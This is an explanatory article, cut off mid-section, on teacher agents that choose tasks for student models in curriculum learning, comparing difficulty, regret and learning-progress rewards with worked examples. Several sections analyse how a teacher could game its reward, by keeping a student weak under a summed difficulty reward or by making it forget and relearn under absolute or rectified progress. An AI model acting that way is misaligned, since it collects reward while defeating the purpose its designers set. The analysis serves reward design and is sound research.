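# Teacher agents rewarded for a student's progress: what they learn to do to their students

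## What a teacher agent is and when its reward is measured

Curriculum learning trains a machine-learning system on a sequence of tasks, usually with easier ones first, when the final task is too hard to learn directly. In automatic curriculum learning, a second program, the teacher, chooses the sequence for the system being trained, the student. Some teachers follow a rule that a person wrote, while others are agents that learn. A learning teacher gives the student a task, receives a numerical reward that depends on the student, and over many rounds shifts towards the choices that brought higher rewards. The tasks may be mazes, starting positions for a robot, or mathematics problems that one language model, the proposer, writes for another, the solver.

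That number is a learning teacher's reward, so its definition largely determines what the teacher learns to do. Some designers base it on how badly the student does on a task, others on how much the student improves with practice. Both are meant to reward good teaching, but only the second depends on whether the student learned anything.

### Two training loops

The student usually learns by reinforcement learning, which means learning from trial and reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in practice this rule is a neural network. A reward is a number that follows an action, and the return is the sum of the rewards up to the end of an attempt, or episode. Training aims to find a policy with a high expected return. Policy-gradient methods do this by adjusting the network's parameters in small steps that make well-rewarded actions more probable. When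 the student is a language model, the action is the text of its answer, and the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A teacher agent trains in an outer loop around the student's training. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning with Gradient Reward Signals* (Campbell and Yoon, 2023), the teacher picks the state from which the student starts to practise. After the student practises and updates its parameters, the teacher records what it observed, what it chose, and how large the student's gradients were (a gradient is the direction and size of the parameter change indicated by a piece of practice). After a fixed number of these rounds, the teacher makes its own policy-gradient update, with the size of the student's gradients as the reward, and the cycle repeats. In one test, a simulated robot hand had to carry a ball to a target. The teacher placed the ball farther from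 the target as training went on, and its students learned faster than students without a teacher. In another environment, AntMaze, students made no real progress with or without a teacher.

The outer loop treats the student's training as part of the environment, much as a robot's training treats the physics of its simulator. In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) stress that this lets the teacher work with any student and any learning algorithm, including those that provide no gradient for an outside optimiser to follow.

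### Teaching as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. A teacher agent, one level above the student, can be described the same way. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) identifies the "curriculum MDP" of 2017 as the first such formulation. Its parts are as follows.

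- The state is the student, as given by its parameters $\theta_t$ after $t$ rounds.
- The action is a task $a_t$.
- The transition is the student update: training on $a_t$ turns $\theta_t$ into $\theta_{t+1}$, with some randomness, because practice is random.
- The reward is the number $r_t$ that the designer computes from the student.

One episode for the teacher can then be the entire training of one student.

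Few teachers observe the student's full state, since a network's parameters are numerous and hard to read. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) give their teacher the student's scores on a fixed set of evaluation environments. Lewandowski and colleagues condense a sample of the student's inputs and outputs into a short vector. Their comparison suggests that how the student is represented matters a great deal. In Four Rooms, a small navigation task, students reached an area under the learning curve of 26.5 when their teacher received this vector and 2.1 when it received the raw parameters, even though the parameters fully determine the student's policy.

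The teacher can be a hand-written rule, a bandit or a trained policy. A hand-written rule is the simplest, such as "pick a task uniformly at random" or "move on once the student scores 90%". A bandit keeps a running estimate of the reward from each task on a fixed list, and picks tasks with higher estimates more often. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) uses a bandit. A trained policy chooses a task based on what it observes of the student. It may build the task from parts, so it can produce mazes or problems that aren't on any list.

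A trained policy can do more than a bandit but needs far more training. If an episode is one student's whole training, then a teacher that needs hundreds of episodes needs hundreds of students. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) used bandits in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* because they wanted to train one student once. Narvekar and Stone (2018) did train a policy in *Learning Curriculum Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, and showed for the first time that a curriculum policy can be learned from experience. In a grid world and in the game Ms. Pac-Man, their teachers' curricula brought students to the target performance at least as fast as existing methods did. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a method that needs less training, in which teacher and student learn side by side. Both act randomly at first, so the teacher may assign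 tasks that are too hard to learn from when the student is least capable.

### Four rewards

Write $s_a(\theta)$ for the score on task $a$ of a student with parameters $\theta$. Four rewards recur in the literature, under varying names.

Learning progress is the change in the student's score on a task over a round of training, $s_a(\theta_{t+1}) - s_a(\theta_t)$. If a student solves 30% of a class of addition problems before a round of practice and 45% after it, the teacher's reward is 0.15.

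Difficulty rewards are calculated from the solve rate $p$, the fraction of the student's attempts at a task that succeed. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both writes coding problems and solves them. Its reward for writing a problem is $1 - p$, or zero if its attempts to solve the problem all succeed or all fail. For example, a problem solved in two of eight attempts gives a reward of 0.75.

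Regret is the best achievable score on a task minus the student's score. The best score is usually unknown, so *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses a second student's score instead. If the second student scores 0.9 in a maze and the first scores 0.4, the teacher's reward is 0.5. If the maze has no path to the goal, both students score 0 and the teacher's reward is 0.

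Measured improvement is the student's gain on separate reference tasks after training on the teacher's tasks, $s_{\text{ref}}(\theta_{t+1}) - s_{\text{ref}}(\theta_t)$. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) rewards a proposer this way. If a student solves 2 of 64 hard reference problems before practice and 4 after, the teacher's reward is about 0.03.

The distinction between learning progress and measured improvement is not always clear. Li and colleagues call their reward learning progress, but it is measured improvement by the definition above, because they compute it on evaluation environments that are never used for training.

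### Before or after the student update

The formulas for learning progress and measured improvement include the new parameters $\theta_{t+1}$, while difficulty and regret depend only on the student before it trains on the task.

In the method of Dennis and colleagues, the teacher builds a maze, two students play in it, and the teacher's reward is the difference between their scores. Only then do the teacher and students update, so the reward for a maze is final before either student has learned from it. Zhao and colleagues describe their proposer's reward as capturing "the expected improvement" of the model after training on a task, but they calculate it from how often the current solver succeeds. Both groups intend the teacher to influence the student, and they base their reward formulas on the reasonable theory that tasks at the edge of a student's ability teach the most. Neither reward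 includes a check on whether that theory holds.

Suppose a teacher can set two kinds of task, and the student succeeds at each 25% of the time. The first is a type of programming exercise that the student is about to master. In the second, the student guesses which of four boxes a random-number generator has picked. If the teacher is rewarded for difficulty, measured as $1 - p$ where $p$ is the student's success rate, its reward is 0.75 for either task. After a round of practice, the student solves 60% of the exercises but still guesses correctly 25% of the time. If the teacher is instead rewarded for learning progress, measured as the increase in $p$, its reward is 0.35 for the exercise and zero for the guessing game.

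This problem was studied before it was framed in terms of teachers and students. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described a system with two parts: a world model that learns to predict the environment, and a controller whose actions determine what data the model receives. In his earlier design, the controller earned reward whenever the model predicted badly. Such a reward draws the controller to the random parts of the environment, where the errors never stop. In the new design, he rewarded the change in the estimated reliability of the model's predictions from before each learning step to after it. In a small artificial world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. He also wrote that the principle applies to selecting training examples for "any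 kind of learning system", which is roughly what a teacher agent does.

The other ancestor is curriculum learning, which Graves and colleagues trace to Jeffrey Elman's 1993 paper *The Importance of Starting Small* and to a revival around 2009. People ordered those early curricula by hand. In 2017, Graves and colleagues and Matiisen and colleagues independently combined the two lines of work by letting a progress reward choose the curriculum. Graves and colleagues observe that measuring how one training sample affects performance on the final objective usually takes too much computation and is sometimes impossible, so they used surrogates such as the drop in error on the sample itself. Sundaram and colleagues give much the same explanation for the difficulty rewards in recent language-model work, which they call "a pragmatic simplification" because a reward that needs no student update avoids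 nesting one training run inside another.

Some rewards fall between the two groups. *CompassPlay* (2026), a self-play method for language models, compares two gradients at the solver's current parameters, one for a verified solution to the proposed task and one for a set of reference problems. If they point the same way, a small step of training on the task should also help on the reference problems. The reward is computed before the update and requires no extra training, but it predicts the update's influence and has little to do with the task's difficulty. The gradient size that Campbell and Yoon use measures how strongly practice pushes the student's parameters but not in which direction, so a task that set the student back could be rewarded as highly as one that helped.

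Measuring the reward after the student's update at least partly closes the gap between what the designer wants and what the teacher is rewarded for. It also gives the teacher an incentive to change the student, which a teacher that considers one task at a time doesn't have under a difficulty or regret reward. When the reward is learning progress or measured improvement, all of it comes from changing the student, and any change that raises the later score increases it.

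### How far ahead the teacher looks

These schemes also differ in the teacher's horizon. A myopic teacher learns only from the reward for its current choice. A far-sighted teacher learns from the sum of rewards over many student updates, often with later rewards discounted, so it can accept a low reward now for higher ones later.

Suppose a teacher has two rounds of training left with a student. Each round on task A adds 0.2 to the student's score. A round on task B adds only 0.05, but it teaches a skill the student needs to learn task C, and a round on C then adds 0.5. A myopic teacher picks A twice, for a total gain of 0.4, while a far-sighted one picks B and then C, for 0.55.

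A student's total improvement over training is the sum of its one-round improvements. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) shows that always choosing the task with the largest next gain maximises this sum if three conditions hold: all tasks matter equally, training on one task has no immediate effect on the scores of others, and training now does not change how much the student can gain later. A student that uses a single network for all tasks will generally violate the second condition, because any update can change its behaviour on every task. The third condition rules out prerequisites, which are much of the reason for having a curriculum.

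It is hard to say in general how much a myopic teacher loses, but one setting is simple enough for exact comparison. *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching* (Lessard, Zhang and Zhu, 2018) considers a student with two adjustable weights that learns by gradient descent. The teacher knows the student completely, may choose any training example within fixed bounds, and must bring the weights to a target in as few steps as possible. A myopic, or greedy, teacher always picks the example that leaves the weights closest to the target after the next step. It needed 219, 241 and 310 steps from three starting points, while planned sequences needed 151, 153 and 259, which is 16% to 37% fewer. The planned routes look circuitous, and an observer judging one step at a time would mark some steps as mistakes. Real teachers know far less about their students, so these figures illustrate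 the effect but can't be used to predict its size elsewhere.

Planning can also change what a teacher tells the student. *Machine Teaching of Active Sequential Learners* (2018) studies a teacher that answers a student's questions. Unlike a "naive" teacher, the planning teacher chooses its answer based on what it will lead the student to ask next.

A teacher's horizon is measured in student updates, not in its own actions. The teacher of Dennis and colleagues plans over many steps to build a single maze, placing the student, then the goal, then obstacles one by one. But its episode ends with that maze's regret, so it is myopic across student updates. The proposer of Sundaram and colleagues is also myopic, because its reward covers ten updates on one batch of problems, after which the student reverts to its earlier parameters.

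Far-sighted teachers are rarer. Narvekar and Stone penalise the teacher for the training time that each task takes until the student masters the target task. Li and colleagues have the teacher maximise the summed gains over a fixed budget of environments and start each episode with a fresh student. Every choice requires a full stretch of student training, so they also train a generative model to produce synthetic records of how students' scores change, and the teacher learns partly from those. Lewandowski and colleagues subtract a point for every step until the student reaches a threshold and add the change in its score along the way. They show that the added term leaves the best possible teaching policy unchanged, but it gives the teacher earlier feedback on which choices helped. On a simulated robot-arm task, it raised the area under the student's learning curve from 16.5 to 34.6. Schmidhuber's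 1991 reward was also far-sighted, since he had the controller maximise a discounted sum of future changes in reliability.

The two distinctions together give four combinations.

| | Myopic: reward of one choice | Far-sighted: rewards summed over many student updates |
|---|---|---|
| Reward computed before the student update | Difficulty (Zhao and colleagues); regret (Dennis and colleagues); as a borderline case, gradient alignment (*CompassPlay*) | None of these schemes |
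| Reward computed across the student update | Learning progress with a bandit teacher (Graves and colleagues; Matiisen and colleagues); measured improvement (Sundaram and colleagues) | Learning progress (Schmidhuber; Lewandowski and colleagues); measured improvement (Li and colleagues); time to mastery (Narvekar and Stone) |

A teacher in the empty cell would be rewarded for difficulty, summed over a student's whole training. It would earn most from a student that stays weak. Ten rounds at a solve rate of 25% bring 7.5, and ten rounds in which the solve rate rises towards 75% bring less. This incentive weakens if the teacher can always find harder tasks that bring the solve rate back down, because then a stronger student doesn't reduce its reward. If harder tasks run out, a teacher that looked far enough ahead would have a reason to keep its student from learning.

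## Learning progress as the teacher's reward

A teacher rewarded for learning progress gains nothing from a student that stays weak. But a student can lose a skill and then make progress on it again. Neural networks tend to lose skill at old tasks when they train on new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Whether the teacher gains from the relearning depends on how its reward counts the earlier drop in score.

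### Signed, rectified and absolute progress

Let $x_t$ be the student's score on a task after $t$ rounds of training. The change over one round can enter the teacher's reward in three forms:

- Signed progress is the change itself, $x_{t+1} - x_t$, so a fall gives the teacher a negative reward.
- Rectified progress is $\max(x_{t+1} - x_t,\, 0)$, which counts gains and treats a fall as zero.
- Absolute progress is $|x_{t+1} - x_t|$, which counts a fall as much as a gain of the same size.

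Curricula often use the absolute value of learning progress. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes the usual practice as prioritizing the tasks with the largest improvements or deteriorations. For future work, it suggests measuring each score after the student has had a chance to adapt to the task.

Suppose one student scores 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 over three rounds, and another scores 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8. The second student learns the task, forgets most of it and learns it again, so its score changes by +0.8, −0.6 and +0.6.

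| Scores | Signed sum | Rectified sum | Absolute sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Both students end with the same skill, but a teacher that maximises the rectified or absolute sum gets more reward from the one that forgot. With the absolute sum, this holds even if the student never recovers. Scores of 0, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 give the teacher a reward of 1.4, against 0.8 for a student that kept what it learned.

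In the signed sum the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the first. The cancellation is incomplete if the teacher discounts later rewards by a factor $g$ between 0 and 1 per round, since a recovery then counts for slightly less than the fall before it. The total becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t (x_{t+1} - x_t) \;=\; (1-g)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t x_{t+1} \;-\; x_0 .$$

To derive this, call the sum on the right $S$. The left side is $S$ minus $\sum g^t x_t$, which equals $x_0 + gS$. The initial score is fixed, so the teacher can raise its total only by raising the student's later scores, and any dip lowers it. The identity also holds if training stops, provided the last score carries forward indefinitely. With $g = 0.9$, the teacher's total is 0.8 for the steady student and $0.8 - 0.54 + 0.486 = 0.746$ for the forgetful one. A far-sighted teacher with this reward would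 accept a dip only if it led to higher scores than the student would otherwise have reached, so it would never gain by making the student forget and relearn the same skill.

Lewandowski and colleagues base their reward on a related argument, a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell about "potential-based" rewards. These rewards add the change in some function of the state, called the potential, to an agent's reward. The additions sum to zero over any path that returns to its starting state, so the agent can't gain extra reward by going in circles. In Lewandowski and colleagues' scheme, the potential is the student's score on a fixed target task, whichever practice task the teacher chose. They also consider training of a fixed length, with no discounting and no reward other than progress, where the policy that maximises progress also maximises the student's final performance.

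The theorem's discounted version adds $g x_{t+1} - x_t$, and the discounted sum of these terms is $-x_0$ whatever the teacher does. The plain difference, $x_{t+1} - x_t$, leaves the $(1-g)$ term in the identity above, so under discounting it favours teachers that raise the score early and keep it high, which a designer would want anyway. In Four Rooms, leaving out the progress term lowered the area under the student's learning curve from 26.5 to 20.3.

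A small change to the reward can invalidate the argument. For students whose scores vary greatly in scale, as in Atari games, Lewandowski and colleagues suggest giving the teacher 1 point for any rise in score and subtracting 1 for any fall. If a student's score rises by 0.1 three times and then falls by 0.3, the student is back where it started, but the teacher has gained 2 points. Their reward also subtracts 1 point per step, or 4 points for this cycle, so the teacher has a net loss of 2. Without that penalty, a teacher could repeat the cycle and collect points indefinitely from a student that never got better.

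### Gains measured before and after each round

The signed sum is safe because each change starts where the previous one ended. This isn't true when a teacher measures only the task it has chosen, just before and just after practice.

A teacher can keep earning reward without improving the student overall if two tasks interfere with each other. Say practice on task A raises its score from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers task B's from 0.8 to 0.2, and practice on B does the reverse. A teacher that alternates between them earns 0.6 every round, while the student's average over the two tasks stays at 0.5. Although the reward is signed, it never includes the falls, because each task's score drops while the teacher is measuring the other. The teacher can settle into this pattern without foresight. A bandit that picks A twice in a row earns nothing the second time, so its estimate for A drops and it switches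 to B, which earns 0.6.

Prediction gain, a reward that Graves and colleagues introduced for curricula, is a before-and-after measure of this kind. Their teacher picks one of $N$ tasks and draws a batch of examples $\mathbf{x}$ from it. The student, a neural network, trains on the batch, and the reward is

$$L(\mathbf{x}, \theta) - L(\mathbf{x}, \theta'),$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the student predicts the examples, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are its parameters before and after the update. The teacher divides this drop by the time needed to process the batch, because it should maximise the rate of progress. It then rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1 and passes it to a bandit algorithm called Exp3.S. The bandit keeps 5% of its choices uniformly random and can shift when a different task becomes the best one.

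Prediction gain does not count a rise in the loss on other tasks, so the alternating pattern is possible in principle. It requires tasks that interfere with one another, but the tasks in these experiments seem to have helped one another more than they interfered. When a teacher trained on another of the paper's rewards chose among 169 copying tasks, the student's loss fell substantially on many tasks that the teacher was not concentrating on. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of question-answering problem, the prediction-gain teacher tended to stay with one kind until the student had mastered it. Its students learned faster and completed more kinds than students whose problems were chosen uniformly at random.

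### Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning

Matiisen and colleagues measure progress in a way that closes this loophole. The simpler of their two formulations works as follows.

1. The teacher picks a task $i$, and the student trains on it for a set number of iterations and returns a score.
2. The reward $r$ is this score minus the score from the last time the student trained on task $i$.
3. The teacher updates its running estimate of progress on the task, $Q_i \leftarrow \alpha r + (1-\alpha) Q_i$, where $\alpha$ sets how fast old rewards fade.
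4. It usually picks the task with the largest $|Q_i|$ next, and sometimes a random one.

In the alternating example, each task scores 0.8 every time the student practises it, so the reward falls to zero once the teacher has tried both. The second formulation is for training batches that mix tasks. The teacher chooses the proportions, and its reward is the total change in the student's scores across all tasks, measured on separate validation examples. In the alternating example, the gain of 0.6 on one task and the loss of 0.6 on the other then cancel immediately. For a student that starts from zero, the rewards in either formulation add up to its final scores.

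Both rewards are signed. The absolute value is used only to choose the next task, where it corrects a problem with how a bandit assigns credit. Suppose the student forgets task A while practising B. The drop in score is measured only when the student next tries A, so the bandit gets a negative reward for picking A. If it used signed estimates, it would then pick A less often, just when the student needed to practise it. With $|Q_i|$, the bandit favours tasks whose scores are falling as well as those whose scores are rising.

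This is a sensible use of information in a hand-written selection rule, because the rule isn't rewarded when the student forgets. But if a designer made absolute progress the reward of a teacher that plans ahead, the teacher would have a reason to cause the falls.

The other three algorithms in the paper differ in how they estimate progress from noisy scores. One trains the student several times on the same task and fits a line to the resulting scores. Another fits a line to the last few scores from each task. The third draws one recent reward at random for each task and chooses the task with the largest reward drawn.

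The researchers tested the method on adding nine-digit numbers, with the length of the numbers as the curriculum. The variants that used absolute values beat the best hand-made curriculum, averaged over three runs. When the teacher controlled the length of each number separately, the task seemed easier, uniform sampling was competitive and the manual curriculum was hard to beat. In Minecraft mazes with up to four rooms, a student that trained only on the hardest mazes made no progress, while the automatic curriculum did about as well as a manually tuned one.

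### Forgetting and rediscovery in Minecraft

A larger experiment in Minecraft compared the rectified and absolute forms directly. Minecraft players gather materials and craft them into tools, which they need to reach further materials. In *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021), Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a student to obtain any of 107 items on request, from dirt to diamond tools, with five minutes of game time per request. They counted an item as found if the student obtained it in more than 5% of attempts.

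Their curriculum keeps two averages of the student's success rate on each item: a fast one that follows recent attempts, and a slow one that smooths the fast one. Progress is the fast average minus the slow one, so it grows when the success rate starts to rise and returns to zero when the rate levels off. Before the subtraction, a reweighting function enlarges differences between low success rates, because the aim was for the student to learn many items a little rather than a few very well. A rise from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as a rise from 60% to 70%. About 90% of practice goes to the 20% of items with the most progress. The researchers chose progress over the success rate itself because chance can keep the success rate at a middling level, as with an item found only in jungles.

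The student also received an exploration bonus for collecting items other than the one requested. The "dynamic" version of the bonus covered only items the student obtained less than 10% of the time.

| How the curriculum chose items | Exploration bonus | Items found |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | None | 17 |
| Uniformly at random | Fixed | 43 |
| Uniformly at random | Dynamic | About 70 |
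| Rectified progress (gains only) | Dynamic | 79 |
| Absolute progress | Dynamic | 82 |

The student found 82 items under the absolute-progress curriculum with the bonus, about 70 under uniform sampling with the same bonus, and 17 under uniform sampling alone, so most of the improvement came from the bonus. Each result comes from a single run, because one run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, though the researchers say they saw little variation between runs.

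The two progress curricula reached similar peak numbers of items, but under the gains-only rule the number repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle with the example of a sapling, which grows on the surface. When the student gets a little better at finding saplings, the rule selects them more often. The student then spends more time on the surface and improves at other surface items, so the rule selects those more often too. Meanwhile the student forgets how to obtain underground items, and the gains-only measure counts this loss as no progress. Only 24 of the 107 items are surface items, so the total drops sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 optimisation steps, the underground items show gains again and the curriculum returns to them. Under the absolute rule, the first losses on underground items brought the curriculum back to them, and occasional practice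 of old items was enough to prevent the collapse.

These cycles came from feedback between the student and a fixed rule that turned progress into sampling probabilities. The experiment had no trained teacher, and nothing in it was rewarded for the student's relearning. A gains-only measure can therefore lead a student to forget and relearn repeatedly even if no agent is trying to maximise it. A teacher trained on rectified progress would have an added incentive to continue the cycle. The student recovered its lost skills quickly, apparently because much of the ability was still latent in the network, so relearning old skills would produce gains faster than learning new ones.

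### Noise that looks like progress

The calculations so far assume exact scores, but a teacher has to estimate them from a limited number of attempts. In the four-box guessing game, there is nothing to learn, and the student's true success rate is always 25%. If the teacher estimates that rate from 20 attempts before a round and 20 after, sampling error alone makes absolute progress average about 0.11 per round and rectified progress about half that. Signed progress still averages zero, because the estimate is equally likely to rise or fall. With 200 attempts each time, absolute progress still averages about 0.035, which is more than a student may gain in a round on a hard task.

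The order of operations matters here. Matiisen and colleagues average the signed changes first and take the absolute value afterwards, so most of the noise cancels. Longer averaging removes more noise but makes the estimate less current. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out this trade-off for an estimate of the slope of the learning curve from two measurements a time $\Delta t$ apart. The expected squared error is approximately

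$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n\,\Delta t^2} + \frac{1}{4}\,c^2\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts in each measurement, $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single attempt and $c$ the curvature of the learning curve. The first term is the noise, which shrinks as the measurements move apart. The second is the error from treating a curved line as straight, which grows. The best interval is $\Delta t = (8\sigma^2 / n c^2)^{1/4}$, so a teacher should look further back when scores are noisy and less far when the student's progress is changing quickly.

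Prediction gain has a different problem with noise, because it tests the student on the same examples it has just trained on. If a task's examples push a parameter up or down with equal force and probability, the student learns nothing from them on average. But each update lowers the loss on the example just used, so the teacher gets a positive reward every time. Graves and colleagues show that, for small steps of gradient descent, expected prediction gain equals the true expected progress on the task plus a term proportional to the variance of the gradients. When two tasks offer equal true progress, the teacher therefore gets more reward on average for choosing the one with noisier gradients.

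Their remedy, self-prediction gain, measures the change in loss on a second batch from the same task. In the example above, loss on the second batch is as likely to rise as to fall, so the reward averages zero. The estimate is unbiased but more variable, and in practice it wasn't clearly better. On bAbI, it beat uniform sampling by less than ordinary prediction gain did. A cruder version of prediction gain, which uses only the size of the gradient, did much worse than uniform sampling on the copying tasks. Graves and colleagues call uniform sampling "a surprisingly strong benchmark". It may do well because the tasks on which a network is learning fastest dominate its updates anyway.

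### Forgetting students and tasks with no progress yet

In *TeachMyAgent*, Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) tested whether a progress-based curriculum can respond when a student suddenly loses its skills. The student was a simulated two-legged walker that had to cross tracks full of stumps, and the teacher chose the height and spacing of the stumps. The researchers completely reset the student twice during 20 million steps of training, so that it had to learn to walk again.

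One of the teachers, ALP-GMM, groups similar tracks and samples more from the groups with high absolute learning progress. By the end of training, its students had mastered 41.6% or 43.0% of 100 test tracks, depending on how much prior information the teacher had about the tasks. Students trained on randomly chosen tracks had mastered 27.8%. Students of GoalGAN, which trains a neural network to generate tasks of intermediate difficulty, had mastered 9.3% or 23.4%.

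Without resets and with full prior information, GoalGAN's students mastered 51.9% of the tracks, slightly more than the 49.3% for ALP-GMM. Romac and colleagues attribute its failure with resets to the store of suitable tasks that it builds up during training. After a reset, those tasks are far too hard for the student, and the teacher is slow to replace them. A teacher can also cope with resets without measuring progress. ADR, which widens the range of tasks as the student masters those at the edge and narrows it when the student fails, reached 39.8% when the researchers gave it the location of the easy tasks.

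In this test, the experimenters caused the forgetting, so it measures how well a teacher repairs lost skills, not whether a teacher would cause the loss. A teacher that repairs skills well may also have a reason to cause their loss. If it were trained to maximise the sum of absolute progress, it would be rewarded twice for each reset, once when the scores fell and again when the student relearned to walk.

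In *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning*, Willems, Lahlou and Bengio (2020) argue that learning progress also directs practice to the wrong tasks, even when the student forgets nothing. They trained a student on three tasks in a small grid world: unlocking a door, unlocking a door and picking up a box, and doing both with a ball blocking the door. Early on, when the student scored zero on all three, the progress-based curriculum spent 66% of its time on the two harder tasks, which the student couldn't yet learn. Around step 500,000, the student had learned the first two tasks, but they still took up 90% of its practice.

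The first figure is roughly what uniform sampling over three tasks would give. When the student makes no progress on any task, the measure gives the teacher no basis for choosing among them. The second figure shows the measure misleading the teacher, because small remaining changes on a nearly mastered task outweigh the zero progress on a task the student hasn't started to solve, even if the student is now ready to learn it.

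The alternative that Willems and colleagues propose gives practice to tasks that are learnable but not yet learned. A task's mastering rate is

$$\frac{\text{recent mean score} - \text{lowest mean score}}{\text{highest mean score} - \text{lowest mean score}},$$

so a value near 1 means that the student has learned the task. A task counts as learnable when the mastering rates of all its prerequisites are high. The rule favours learnable tasks with a low mastering rate and reduces practice on tasks whose successors the student has already learned. It still uses learning progress, with a weight of 0.4 against 0.6 for incomplete mastery, in case the estimate of the highest possible score is wrong.

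In a six-stage curriculum of corridors, keys and locked rooms, the median student under the progress-based rule still scored near zero on the three hardest stages after 10 million frames. Under the mastering-rate rule, three quarters of the students scored above 0.8 after 6 million. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the mastering-rate rule requires a person to specify which tasks come before others and give rough minimum and maximum scores. The researchers consider this little extra work, and it was for their tasks, which had an obvious order. It would be more work for hundreds of tasks with no natural order.

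Pappalardo and colleagues get this kind of information from a language model. Before training starts, they ask the model which tasks would make others easier to learn, and which tasks the student could probably begin to learn directly, given what it can already do. They use the first set of answers to give more weight to progress on a task if it should help with important tasks that the student hasn't solved. They use the second to choose among tasks where the student has never succeeded and past progress gives no guidance.

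The method was tested on 256 goals in Craftax, a survival and crafting game. It helped most when the aim was to reach a single target goal, including targets on which an ordinary progress-based curriculum made little or no progress. When the aim was to do well on all the goals, the gains were modest for a student that could use only basic actions and larger for one that could also use behaviours it had already learned. The method models how one task benefits another but not how it harms it, so the teacher could not use the language model's estimates to identify tasks that interfere with each other.

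### Progress-based curricula for language models

*PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to training language models on reasoning problems, using a bandit to divide practice among several sets of problems. The student learns with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and makes the above-average ones more probable. An answer's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, measured in standard deviations.

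Several earlier curricula favoured problem sets with large advantages, positive or negative. Yu and colleagues argue that this measures the size of the update a set can produce, but not whether the update makes the student better. They therefore assign each set the value

$$u = (1 + s)\,a,$$

where $a$ is the average absolute advantage over recent training steps and $s$ is a measure of progress. To compute $s$, they fit a line to the set's recent average rewards and divide its slope by the sum of the absolute slopes for all sets. In two experiments, one with problems at several levels of difficulty and one with problems from several domains, students reached higher final averages than with random sampling or with curricula based on advantages alone. They also needed fewer steps to reach comparable scores.

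The progress term here is signed, so a set on which the student is getting worse receives less weight, whereas Matiisen and colleagues give a forgotten task more. The bandit can still return to such a set, because the method adds uncertainty to every estimate after each step and so keeps trying neglected sets.

The other term, $a$, is close to a measure of difficulty. If answers are either right or wrong and the student solves a fraction $p$ of its attempts at a problem, the average absolute advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is largest when $p$ is one half, whether or not the student is learning anything. For the four-box guessing game it is 0.87. The game keeps that value indefinitely, because zero progress leaves the multiplier at 1. Problems that the student solves 10% of the time, and whose rising scores make up a fifth of the total slope, would get $0.6 \times 1.2 = 0.72$. The bandit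 would therefore tend to give the student more practice on the guessing game.

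## Difficulty as a substitute for learning

A solve rate is easier to measure than learning progress, because it comes from attempts the student already makes during training. Many designers therefore reward the teacher for tasks of intermediate difficulty, which the student solves some of the time. They assume that a student that sometimes solves a task can learn to solve it reliably.

### No signal at the extremes

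A teacher has good reason to avoid tasks that are much too hard or too easy, because GRPO and similar methods train a student only on differences in reward within a group of its answers. If the student writes eight answers to a problem and all are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the group's average, so no answer becomes more or less probable and the student learns nothing from the problem.

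In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, made 64 attempts at each of 2,000 competition mathematics problems and never solved 147 of them, about 7%. In training, a group of eight attempts at one of these problems would almost always be eight failures.

### The variance of success

A common measure of intermediate difficulty is the variance of the student's reward. Let $r$ be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let $p$ be the solve rate. The mean of $r$ is $p$. Since $r^2 = r$, the mean of $r^2$ is also $p$, and so

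$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}[r^2] - (\mathbb{E}[r])^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

The value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 at a solve rate $p$ of 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 again at 0.9. The reward that Zhao and colleagues use in *Absolute Zero*, $1-p$, is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at the same solve rates, so it is highest for the hardest tasks that the student ever solves.

The variance also limits how much a student can improve in one update. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call $p(1-p)$ the "learnability" of a question. If $J$ is the student's expected score, a small step of size $\beta$ along the gradient of $J$ raises it by about $\beta \|\nabla J\|^2$. Under a simplifying assumption about correlations between the steps of an answer, they show that

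$$\|\nabla J\|^2 \le F \, p(1-p),$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the student's parameters affect the probabilities of its answers.

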